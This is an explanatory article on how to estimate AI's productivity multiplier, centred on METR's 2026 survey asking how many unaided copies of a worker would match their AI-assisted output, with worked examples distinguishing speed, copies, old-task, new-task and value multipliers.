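# How many copies of yourself would match your AI-assisted output? Estimating the productivity multiplier of AI

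## What the copies question asks

The productivity multiplier of AI is the factor by which AI raises a person's output. At 2x, a person produces twice as much with AI as without it. Researchers and companies often ask workers to estimate the multiplier, and the answers depend a good deal on the wording of the question.

Between February and April 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers. Half of them regularly used Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Coding agents are programs built on language models that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. METR asked respondents to imagine that their team had to replace them with "people just like you (same skills, same knowledge)" who had no access to AI. METR then asked, "how many copies of you would it need to hire?"

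An answer of 3 means three unaided copies would match one person with AI. An answer of 1 means AI makes no difference, and anything below 1 means the person would do better without it. The condition about skills and knowledge rules out a comparison with an average new hire, who would need time to learn the job. The hiring story also encourages respondents to consider the whole job rather than just the task where AI helped most. METR meant the question to measure value, in the sense of what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", rather than speed, and the two can differ considerably.

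### One engineer's answer

A small example from a separate note by METR shows what goes into an answer. A software engineer works eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, and the engineer finishes four of each. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

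At the old rate of an hour apiece, this output would take 12 hours, or one and a half working days, so the engineer might answer that the team would need 1.5 copies.

Other answers are just as easy to defend. Perhaps nobody would have wanted eight pull requests if each had taken as long as it did without AI. If the engineer counts only the original four documents and four pull requests, AI cuts the time from eight hours to six, and the answer is 8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.33. The engineer might instead compare the value of each day's work. METR supposes for illustration that value equals the square root of documents times pull requests, so extra code adds less value when the number of documents stays the same. The day without AI is then worth √(4 × 4) = 4 and the day with AI √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66. The ratio, and so the number of copies, is 1.41.

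All of this assumes that output grows in proportion to the number of copies. Real colleagues' output does not, because they have to divide the work and keep one another informed. It also assumes that the engineer knows how long each task would have taken without AI.

### A comparison that nobody observes

The counterfactual baseline is the imagined situation without AI. An engineer's month with AI leaves a record in documents, code and a calendar. The same month without AI never happened, so the engineer has to imagine that side of the ratio. This is why METR warns that survey results "are not necessarily grounded in reality".

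Records of finished work do not show what would have happened without AI. When the research group Epoch AI estimated the human effort behind code that engineers had written with AI, it had no unaided engineers for comparison and relied on estimates from language models. It also noted that engineers without AI would not reproduce the same code by hand, but would build less or build differently. The copies question partly avoids this problem, because the imagined copies need only be as useful to the team as the person they replace. But a respondent who pictures them reproducing last month's code line by line will give too high a number.

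The usual remedy is a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people or tasks by chance to AI or no AI. Researchers can then credit the average difference to AI. Even a trial cannot show what one particular person would have done otherwise, and it has become hard to recruit people to work without AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report a significant increase in developers who stayed out of METR's newer trial because they did not want to work without AI. The researchers think this probably makes the measured gain too small.

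### Baseline, period and output

"Without AI" can mean more than one thing. METR uses an average workday in 2021 as its example of work before AI. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, asks about a whole company: by what factor would it have to grow, with new people of similar skills and knowledge but no AI, to be as well off as it is now? In a related question about working faster, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lets the imagined staff have either no AI or "only 2020 AIs". It is also somewhat unclear which self a respondent should copy. An engineer who has relied on agents for two years may be slower without them now than in 2021. METR's phrase "same skills, same knowledge" seems to refer to the present-day person, though few respondents are likely to consider the distinction.

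The baseline can also be an older model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or its newer Fable 5. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. That figure covers only the step from one model to the other. If Opus 4.6 had already doubled output on the same work, the multiplier against no AI would be 2 × 1.8 = 3.6x. Adding the gains of 100% and 80% would wrongly give 2.8x.

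Some questionnaires don't specify a baseline. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, which the company gave its staff in August 2025, had options such as "I get less done than before" and "I get 20-40% more done in the same time". Respondents could take "before" to mean before AI, before the current model or before a change of job. The top option was anything over 100%, so people who would answer 3 copies and people who would answer 10 had to choose the same option.

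A multiplier also needs a date, because the tools change quickly. When asked with the same wording about both dates, METR's median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. The length of the period matters too. An engineer estimating the gain over a week may count every feature that works at the end of it, but over a year would have to subtract the hours spent repairing some of those features. METR set the period at one month in a companion question, which asked how many months it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's.

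In the example of the engineer's day, the multiplier depended on whether output was measured in tasks, time or value. An easy mistake is to apply one task's multiplier to the whole job. If a task took a fifth of the week and AI makes it five times as fast, the old week's work now takes 0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 5 = 0.84 of a week, so the multiplier for the job is about 1.19x.

A published figure can specify the baseline and leave the other points open. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its technical staff put their uplift from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, at around 4x "relative to zero AI assistance". Redwood Research objected that nobody outside the company could tell what it meant by productivity. The claim might be that AI was worth as much as having all staff work four times faster at everything, including meetings. Or it might be the much weaker claim that the tasks people now do would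 take four times as long without AI.

### Percentages, hours and multipliers

Uplift is the percentage gain over the baseline, so the multiplier is 1 plus the uplift. An uplift of 100% is a 2x multiplier, and an uplift of 152% is a 2.52x multiplier.

Time saved converts differently. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), it is 1 minus the time with AI divided by the time without AI. A task that takes 90 minutes unaided, and 80% less with AI, takes 18 minutes. Five such tasks fit into the original 90 minutes, so 80% less time is 5x. Anthropic also puts this result as Claude speeding up tasks "by about 80%", which a hasty reader could take for 1.8x. The general rule is:

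multiplier = 1 + uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time saved)

| Multiplier | Uplift | Time saved on the same work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 25% | 20% |
| 1.5x | 50% | 33% |
| 2x | 100% | 50% |
| 2.52x | 152% | 60% |
| 4x | 300% | 75% |
| 5x | 400% | 80% |
| 10x | 900% | 90% |

Towards the bottom of the table, small differences in time saved make large differences in the multiplier. Someone who guesses 90% when the truth is 80% will get twice the true multiplier.

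Time savings are also commonly measured in hours per week. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week with AI dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. Saving ten hours can mean doing 40 hours of work in 30, which is a multiplier of 1.33x, or still working 40 hours but finishing what would have taken 50, which is 1.25x.

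### One number for many answers

Suppose four people answer 1.5, 2, 2 and 8. The median, the middle of the sorted answers, is 2. The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by four, 13.5 ÷ 4 ≈ 3.4. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product, ∜48 ≈ 2.6.

Which average to use depends on what one wants to know and how much one trusts the estimate of 8. If the four people are equally productive without AI and all their estimates are right, it would take 13.5 copies to replace them, and 3.4 per person is the correct average. If the 8 is exaggerated and the true figure is 4, the arithmetic mean drops to 2.4 and the geometric mean to 2.2, while the median stays at 2.

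The geometric mean suits multiplicative errors, where a person is as likely to report double the true multiplier as half of it. For example, two people with a true multiplier of 2 might answer 1 and 4. The geometric mean of these answers is 2, while the arithmetic mean is 2.5. METR considers such errors plausible but does not think it is obvious which statistic is most appropriate.

These choices affect comparisons between published figures. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a median uplift of 100% and a mean of 152% from Claude Opus 4.6 among 16 staff, whose answers ranged from 30% to 700%. As multipliers, the median is 2x, the mean is 2.52x, and the range is 1.3x to 8x. The 4x reported for Mythos Preview two months later was a geometric mean. The geometric mean of unequal answers is always below the arithmetic mean, so February's geometric mean would be below 2.52x, and the rise between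 the two polls would be larger than a comparison of 2.52x with 4x suggests.

### Who wants the number

Employers want to know whether AI tools are worth paying for, and a survey like Atlassian's gives them some evidence. Economists study the effect on firms and countries, where the estimates are smaller. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. They predicted an average productivity gain of 1.4%, or 1.014x, over the next three. These results can be consistent with an engineer answering 2 to the copies question, because a firm's figure covers everyone on the payroll, and the executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average.

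AI companies and their outside evaluators have a more specific reason to ask. Anthropic warns that if AI speeds up AI development, progress could become too fast for present methods of assessing and reducing risk to work. The company therefore monitors whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI research and development. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it concluded that this had not happened. METR examined the same question from outside in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

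Forecasters use the number too. The Redwood Research essay considered it very unlikely that AI helped Anthropic as much as having its staff work four times faster at everything would. It tentatively estimated that proof of such a large benefit would have moved its median forecast for a fully automated coder from about four years away to about 1.3.

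## Speed, copies and value: what a multiplier can measure

In his Redwood Research essay, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes four things a company could mean when it calls its staff "4x more productive". The company could truthfully report a different figure under each meaning.

### Four meanings of "4x"

Serial labor acceleration compares the company with an imagined one whose staff have no AI but work X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. In parallel labor acceleration, the imagined staff work at normal speed, but there are X times as many of them. In both cases, X is the number at which the company would be indifferent between its present situation and the imagined one.

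Current work acceleration is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI. It corresponds to the new-task multiplier, because people chose last week's tasks knowing AI was available. The fraction of work done by AI could be, for example, the share of lines of code AI wrote.

| Greenblatt's term | Imagined situation without AI | Term used here |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | The same staff work X times faster at everything | Serial multiplier |
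| Parallel labor acceleration | The company has X times as many similar staff | Copies multiplier |
| Current work acceleration | The same staff do last week's work again and take X times as long | New-task multiplier |
| Fraction of work done by AI | None (the figure is a share of present output) | No equivalent |

The fraction of work done by AI does not determine any of the other measures. Suppose AI now writes 90% of the code for the engineer in the earlier example, who spent four hours of an eight-hour day on code. If directing and checking the AI took no time, the same work would take 4.4 hours, a multiplier of 1.8x. If directing and checking took 3.6 hours, there would be no gain. AI's share would also be 90% if the engineer wrote as much code by hand as before and the AI added nine times as much, most of it unneeded. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written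 by AIs?*, from October 2025, Greenblatt guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of low-value code. The share also depends on what counts as code. Greenblatt's understanding was that AI wrote about half the lines Anthropic merged into its shared code, but probably closer to 90% of all code that was of any use, including scripts that people ran once.

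Greenblatt considers the serial multiplier one of the most relevant measures for forecasting, but it also has problems. A reader of the Redwood Research essay points out in a comment that very fast staff without AI would still write less code than ordinary staff with AI. Writing code by hand would still be slow compared with their other work, so they would use their extra speed elsewhere. The two companies in the comparison would therefore do different work, equal only in value.

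Some of what AI does may also have no human substitute. Greenblatt's earlier essay, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, used nearly the same definition but let the imagined fast staff keep any AI public in January 2023. A commenter objected that companies train reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) partly with data that other models generate or grade. Without those other models, staff working at double speed might be unable to train a comparable reasoning model. An unremarkable older model could then count as having more than doubled the company's labor. Greenblatt replied that the definition should cover only work employees do or might typically do. The commenter answered that this could miss an AI that helps little with ordinary work but is extremely good at mass-producing training environments.

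### Why it takes more than four copies to match 4x speed

Redwood Research considers a parallel acceleration of X "much less useful" than a serial acceleration of X. Four people have to divide a job that one person working four times as fast can do alone. It therefore takes more than four copies to match one person at 4x speed, so the same benefit from AI gives a larger copies multiplier than serial multiplier. METR therefore expected its survey respondents to give higher numbers for copies than for months, but their answers did not clearly follow this pattern.

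Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without having to communicate, as in reaping wheat or picking cotton. Software developers have to train newcomers, and the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. They also have to coordinate. If everyone's part depends on everyone else's, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is one pair for two people, six for four and 45 for ten. Some work also has to happen in sequence. Brooks gave debugging as an example and compared it to pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it.

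One of Brooks's examples shows how extra people can fail to help. A manager estimates a job at 12 person-months and assigns three people for four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one, which leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two people make progress. At the end of that month, at least seven person-months of work remain, and five people have one month to finish. The project finishes as late as if nobody had joined.

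Copies of the same person, like METR's imagined hires, would need no training because they would already know what that person knows. In Brooks's example, five trained people could do nine person-months of work in 1.8 months and meet the deadline if dividing the work took no extra time. But the copies would still have to coordinate and wait for one another.

Research has the further problem of duplication. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts it with manufacturing, where doubling every input at least doubles the output because one can always do the same thing twice. A second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, since two copies of a paper are worth no more than one. Trammell also remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than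 an Einstein and a Bohr. This was said of AI systems with the same biases, but it seems to apply equally well to METR's "people just like you", who would tend to have the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes.

### Converting copies into speed

A simple model of these losses supposes that N copies produce N^λ times as much as one person, where the exponent λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. A person working S times as fast produces S times as much. The two are equal when N^λ = S, so:

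copies multiplier = serial multiplier^(1/λ)

At λ = 0.7, a 2x serial gain equals 2^(1/0.7) ≈ 2.7 copies, and a 4x gain equals about 7.2 copies. Four copies equal a serial gain of only 4^0.7 ≈ 2.6x.

| λ | Copies equal to 1.2x speed | Copies equal to 2x speed | Copies equal to 4x speed | Speed equal to 4 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 4 | 4x |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 3.5x |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 2.6x |
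| 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 2.3x |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 4 | 16 | 2x |

The choice between speed and copies hardly matters for someone who gains 20% from AI, but for someone who gains 300% it matters more than most other details of the question. At λ = 0.7, a reader who takes "four copies" to mean "four times as fast" overstates the speedup by about half.

The exponent comes from the economics of research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of estimating an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

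growth rate of technology = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, I is the amount of research effort and θ is a constant. β measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances. λ measures how progress at a given moment responds to more effort at that moment, so it is the relevant parameter for copies. At λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 1.6. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect.

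No one seems to have a reliable value of λ for AI research or for software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) uses 0.6, but says in a footnote that good evidence for the value is lacking. Studies of software teams disagree on whether output per person falls as teams grow. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) examined why researchers using similar data from the code-sharing site GitHub had reached opposite conclusions, and itself found that productivity fell with team size. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the central analysis with four different tools and found the same negative relationship with each. But *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study in which the output of open-source projects grew faster than their teams, though the effect weakened above ten members. That would put λ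 above 1. All of these results are correlations across projects that differ in much more than size, and whose members are not copies of one another, so they are weak evidence about how much copies of one person would produce.

λ should be close to 1 when a job consists of many separate pieces. Two copies of someone who answers unrelated customer queries would answer about twice as many. For an engineer designing a single system λ is probably lower, and for a task whose steps must follow one another it is near 0. It can also change with the number of copies. Two may find it easy to share an engineer's week, while ten could run out of separate things to do.

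Any fixed λ above 0 also implies that enough copies can match any speed. At λ = 0.7, 27 copies would equal one person working ten times as fast. Trammell finds this extrapolation implausible. However many engineers joined a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. Brooks likewise thought that the number of independent subtasks limits how many people can usefully work on a project. So the formula is a reasonable guide for multipliers of 2 or 3, but no number of copies may be enough to match a very large one.

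### Old tasks, new tasks and value

The time AI saves depends on which tasks you count, and AI changes which tasks people do. Moving time towards tasks that AI has made faster is called task substitution. METR therefore separates three multipliers. For the engineer who finished four documents and four pull requests a day without AI, and four documents and eight pull requests with it, the old-task multiplier was 1.33x, the new-task multiplier was 1.5x and the value multiplier was 1.41x.

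The value multiplier is in the middle for a general reason. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, a companion paper to METR's note, prove that under certain assumptions:

old-task multiplier ≤ value multiplier ≤ new-task multiplier

Let t₀ and t₁ be the time each task takes without and with AI, and x₀ and x₁ the number of times the person does it before and after AI arrives. Adding up over all tasks (Σ), and writing u for the value of a set of tasks, the definitions are:

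- old-task multiplier = Σ t₀x₀ ÷ Σ t₁x₀
- new-task multiplier = Σ t₀x₁ ÷ Σ t₁x₁
- value multiplier = u(x₁) ÷ u(x₀)

The engineer's day shows why the value multiplier can't be lower than the old-task multiplier. With AI, the old day's work takes six hours instead of eight. The engineer could spend the other two hours on more of the same and finish a third more of everything, or 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests. If a third more of everything is worth a third more, this would give a value multiplier of 1.33, equal to the old-task multiplier. The engineer chose a different mix, which a sensible person would do only if it was at least as good.

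The upper limit comes from what the engineer could have done before AI. The new day's work would then have taken 12 hours, so in eight hours the engineer could have done two-thirds of it, or 2.67 documents and 5.33 pull requests. That option was worth two-thirds of the new day. The engineer preferred to do four of each, so the old day must have been worth at least two-thirds of the new one. The new day is therefore worth at most 1.5 times the old one, and 1.5 is the new-task multiplier.

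Economists have long had the same result for prices. When some goods become cheaper, comparing the cost of a shopper's old basket at the old and new prices (a Laspeyres price index) understates the shopper's gain, because the shopper can now buy more of the cheaper goods. Comparing the cost of the new basket at both sets of prices (a Paasche index) overstates the gain, because the shopper would not have chosen that basket at the old prices. The economist Alexander Konüs showed in 1924 that the true change in the cost of living lies between the two. METR's version replaces money with hours and goods with tasks, so the old-task multiplier is the inverse of a Laspeyres index and the new-task multiplier is the inverse of a Paasche index.

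In this example, the value multiplier is also the serial multiplier. To create as much value without AI, the engineer would need to work 1.41 times as many hours or 1.41 times as fast. Either way, the engineer would do best to finish about 5.7 documents and 5.7 pull requests, rather than the four documents and eight pull requests finished with AI. The reader of Redwood Research's essay described this change in the mix of work. At λ = 0.7, 1.41x speed is equivalent to about 1.6 copies. So for the same AI and working day, the engineer could correctly report 1.33, 1.41, 1.5 or 1.6, depending on the question.

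### A larger speed-up

The three measures are close together when AI makes pull requests twice as fast, but METR gives another example in which they are far apart. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. Value is again the square root of documents times pull requests, which is highest when the engineer spends half the day on each kind of work, however long each task takes. In eight hours, the engineer therefore finishes four documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and four of each with it.

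| | AI halves the time for pull requests | AI makes pull requests five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per pull request | 1 without AI, 0.5 with it | 5 without AI, 1 with it |
| Day without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| Day with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Old-task multiplier | 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33x (+33%) | 8 ÷ 4.8 = 1.67x (+67%) |
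| Value multiplier | √32 ÷ √16 = 1.41x (+41%) | √16 ÷ √3.2 = 2.24x (+124%) |
| New-task multiplier | 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5x (+50%) | 24 ÷ 8 = 3x (+200%) |

Larger speed-ups widen the gaps between the measures further. If pull requests became 30 times faster, the old-task multiplier would be 1.94x, the value multiplier √30 ≈ 5.5x and the new-task multiplier 15.5x. The old-task multiplier can never reach 2x, because the four documents in the old day's work still take four hours. In these examples the value multiplier is the geometric mean of the other two, but this follows from METR's formula and isn't true in general.

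Where the value multiplier falls between its limits depends on how well one kind of work can replace the other. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, models this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At σ = 0, the two kinds of work are useful only in fixed proportions, for example when every pull request needs its own document. At σ = 1 and with time evenly split, the model gives the same results as METR's square-root formula. At higher values, extra code can increasingly make up for missing documents. If a person spent a share β of the time on code before AI, and AI makes coding g times as fast, then:

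value multiplier = [β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

This expression is undefined at σ = 1, but it approaches g^β as σ approaches 1. The next table applies the formula to a person who spent half their time coding and now codes five times as fast.

| σ | Share of time on code with AI | Old-task multiplier | Value multiplier | New-task multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 1.67x | 1.67x | 1.67x |
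| 0.5 | 31% | 1.67x | 1.91x | 2.24x |
| 1 | 50% | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3x |
| 2 | 83% | 1.67x | 3x | 4.33x |

When the mix of tasks cannot change, all three measures are equal. The more freely people can switch to what AI does well, the more value they gain, and the more the old-task multiplier understates that gain. How people spend their time gives some indication of which row applies. An engineer who spends less time on code than before AI, even though code is now much faster to produce, probably needs the other work to make use of the code. An engineer who now spends the whole week coding is nearer the bottom of the table, unless there is some other reason for the change.

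### Cadillac tasks

The new-task multiplier is least informative when people take up work that they would never have done by hand. METR calls something a Cadillac task if a person does it only because AI has made it cheap, and it adds little value. METR had expected to find many of these in its survey, such as academics using AI to make small websites. Suppose a website would take 30 times as long without AI, and an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week on it. Even if AI does nothing for the rest of the week, the new-task multiplier is:

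0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x

The old-task multiplier in that week is 1x, because the academic's former tasks take as long as before. The value multiplier is somewhere in between. The academic didn't think the website was worth the 120 hours it would have taken by hand, but did think it was worth four, so its value is between 4 and 120 hours of ordinary work. If it is worth six hours, the week is worth 42 hours instead of 40, and the value multiplier is 1.05x.

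Cunningham and Whitfill use a demand curve to explain the problem. The curve shows how often a person would do a task depending on how long it takes. When the task becomes faster, the true gain is the area under the curve between the old time and the new one. The new-task calculation instead multiplies the full time saved per task by the number of tasks done at the new speed, as if the person would have done just as many at the old speed. The person would have done almost no Cadillac tasks at the old speed, so the calculation can exaggerate the gain by any factor.

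In Cunningham and Whitfill's own example, one of them began building apps for personal use with Claude Code once Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could produce a working app at the first attempt. Earlier tools had also reduced the time needed, but not enough to make the apps worth building. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain. But this person had written almost no such software before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much compared with the effort they used to require. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common, and that they partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest. They do not measure how much time people spend on these tasks.

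Kwa lists examples from METR's own staff: a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, a web interface for following long agent runs, and a complete rework of a project's statistics for one check. Kwa also argues that such work can't be worthless, because a sensible person will spend an hour on it only if that hour is worth at least as much as an hour of ordinary coding. If AI makes the work 25 times as fast, that hour replaces 25 hours of work by hand, so each hour of work by hand must be worth at least 1/25, or 4%, of an hour of ordinary coding.

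Some tasks that people began doing after AI arrived are not Cadillac tasks. A biologist who could not program may have needed a particular analysis for years but had no way to do it. The new-task multiplier could be 30x for both that analysis and a decorative website, though the analysis might be the most valuable thing the biologist does all year. METR's survey notes that measures of speed can miss higher-value work of this kind. Distinguishing the two tasks requires estimating what each result was worth.

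### When the ordering fails

The proof assumes that people divide their time to get the most value, and that they know how much AI speeds up each task. Kwa calls the assumption of rational time use "somewhat dubious", since convenience, company policy and enjoyment also influence what people do. Suppose the engineer in METR's first example enjoys coding with AI so much that they spend seven of their eight hours on it. The day yields one document and 14 pull requests, which would have taken 15 hours by hand, so the new-task multiplier is about 1.9x. The day is worth √14 ≈ 3.7 by METR's formula, compared with 4 for a day without AI. The value multiplier is therefore 0.94x, below the old-task multiplier of 1.33x.

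The new-task multiplier can also fall below the old-task multiplier. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that AI helps most with documents, and spends six hours on them and two on code. The engineer finishes six documents and four pull requests, which would have taken ten hours without AI. The new-task multiplier is then 1.25x, compared with 1.33x for the old tasks, and the value multiplier is 1.22x. METR mentions other reasons the order might reverse. People may spend time on a tool now because they expect to get better at it. It is also hard to give workers an incentive to maximize their productivity, and there is no standard way to divide a day into tasks.

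The proof also assumes that doing twice as much of everything creates twice as much value. This is often false, because a team may have little use for the second half. If value in the first example were the fourth root of documents times pull requests, instead of the square root, the engineer's best choices would stay the same, but the day with AI would be worth only 1.19 times as much as the day without it, which is below the old-task multiplier of 1.33x. Creating the same value without AI would still take 1.41 times as long. So with diminishing returns, "how much more valuable is your work?" and "how long would equally valuable work have taken you?" have different answers, even for a person who makes no mistakes.

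Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord criticized METR's economists for their assumptions about value. The economists replied that they had simplified, but that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions. This is at least partly right for measures in hours. The old-task multiplier is still a lower limit on how much longer it would take to create the value of the old day without AI. The new-task multiplier is still an upper limit on how much longer it would take to create the value of the new day without AI, as in METR's question about months. Without the assumption of proportional value, these limits apply to two different quantities.

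### Which tasks a published figure covers

It is not always clear whether a published figure applies to old or new tasks. The tasks in a randomized trial depend on what participants had in mind when they chose them. METR thinks the developers in its 2025 trials probably chose tasks partly with AI in mind, so the results are not purely old-task or new-task multipliers.

Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations has a similar difficulty. The company found that people regularly used Claude for tasks making up about 11% of work in the US economy, weighted by wages, and that Claude cut the time for these tasks by 80%, which is a 5x speed-up. It multiplied 11% by the natural logarithm of 5 to get a productivity gain of around 17%. The logarithm comes from an approximation called Hulten's theorem, which for a change this large holds only if people keep spending the same share of their time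 on each kind of task. The same method reproduces the value multiplier in METR's second example, where half the time goes to tasks with a 5x speed-up and e^(0.5 × ln 5) ≈ 2.24.

METR thinks the result is more likely to be too high than too low, even though the 11% describes how people worked before AI, which might suggest a lower limit, like an old-task multiplier. The categories of work come from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and each covers many different jobs. Translating written material, for example, includes some texts that Claude can translate in seconds and others that need a specialist. If people bring Claude mostly the easy ones, or take on easy ones they would otherwise have skipped, the 5x speed-up doesn't apply to the category as a whole. In the extreme case, there could be a very large speed-up on the conversations Anthropic sees and almost no gain in value.

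Windfall Trust was not convinced by this example. It argues that chatbots can translate or write a text from beginning to end, and that O*NET's categories are already narrow, so there may be little reason to divide them further. Who is right depends on how much the time AI saves varies between tasks within a category. Conversation records alone cannot settle this, because they leave out the work that people did without Claude.

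## What 349 technical workers reported

A survey can cover all of a person's work, including work that doesn't appear in an AI company's records. METR's survey, conducted from February to April 2026, was larger than the comparable surveys METR lists, the biggest of which had 132 participants. It also had separate questions about the speed and the value of people's work.

### Who took part

The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years, programming with AI for 19 months, and using coding agents for seven months. About half were based in the US and a quarter in Europe.

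METR found most of the participants through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their professional contacts. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200 each. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts.

A response rate this low can bias the results if people with large gains are more likely to answer. Suppose METR emailed 1,000 people, of whom 600 have a true multiplier of 1.2x and 400 have one of 2x. If 1% of the first group and 3.5% of the second respond, METR gets six answers of 1.2x and 14 of 2x. The response rate is 2% and the median answer is 2x, although most of the people emailed have a multiplier of only 1.2x. The real survey could also be biased towards low answers. METR suspects that people who finish such a survey may have thought a lot about the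 topic or have unusual views on AI, and they could include sceptics.

METR removed ten of the 359 people who responded. It gave points for signs of careless or contradictory answers and excluded anyone with more than five. For example, a respondent got three points for claiming longer experience with AI agents than with language models, which is impossible because the agents run on language models. By far the most common problem was reporting shares of working time that added up to much more than 100%. About a third of respondents had no points.

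A few of the rules could exclude people with unusual but coherent views. Anyone who answered 0.6x or less on one measure and 1.67x or more on another got six points, enough for removal. Yet a person might believe that AI makes each task much faster and the work as a whole much less valuable. With only ten removals, this can't have moved the medians much. METR found that most of its main results did not depend on how strict the filter was, but the speed median could shift because it was close to a boundary, and the forecast for 2027 rose somewhat under very strict filters.

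### Four questions and their answers

METR asked one question about speed and three about value. The last column of the table shows how a person with a 2x multiplier would answer each question in the simplest case.

| Question | What the respondent estimates | Answer at 2x |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How much longer the same tasks would take without AI | Twice as long |
| Months | Months needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's | 2 months |
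| Copies | Copies of the respondent, without AI, that the team would need to hire | 2 copies |
| Fraction | Share of the value the respondent would still produce without AI | 50% |

The median answers to the three value questions were between 1.4x and 2x, and the median answer to the speed question was 3x. The reported gain in value could therefore range from 40% to 100%, depending on which value question was used.

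METR also asked one of the value questions about March 2025 and March 2027. The median estimate was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and the median prediction for March 2027 was 2.5x. That is a perceived increase of about 54% in the first year and an expected increase of 25% in the second.

The 1.3x figure for 2025 is weak evidence because people gave it a year later, alongside their estimate for the present. Anyone who knows that the tools have improved will give a lower number for the past, whether or not they remember their work at the time. METR points out that 1.3x agrees with the gain of about 32% that developers perceived in its trial from early 2025. But *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks in that trial took 19% longer with AI. The survey therefore agrees with a perception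 that was wrong, at least for the 16 developers in the trial.

### Whether respondents told the quantities apart

METR expected the multiplier for speed (3x) to be higher than the one for value (1.4x to 2x), since AI leads people to take on quick tasks of lower value. Both results can be right for a person who, as in METR's square-root example, keeps spending the same share of their time on each kind of work when AI arrives. If AI makes 38% of the week's work 6.3 times as fast, the new-task multiplier is 3x and the value multiplier is 2x. If it makes 12% of the week's work 18 times as fast, the new-task multiplier is still 3x but the value multiplier is only 1.4x.

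This works only if respondents were thinking of their present tasks. METR acknowledges that people can also answer a speed question about the tasks they would have done without AI. If people use their time well, a 3x speedup on those tasks should not go with a value multiplier of only 2x.

METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not larger. Perhaps people spend less time than METR thought on low-value work that AI has made quick. The value answers may also be too high. METR considers value harder to think about than speed and believes that people commonly think in terms of speed, so respondents might start from how much faster the work feels and adjust down only a little.

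METR was also surprised that answers to the copies question were not clearly higher than answers to the months question. If the exponent λ is 0.7, someone who answers 2 months should answer about 2.7 copies.

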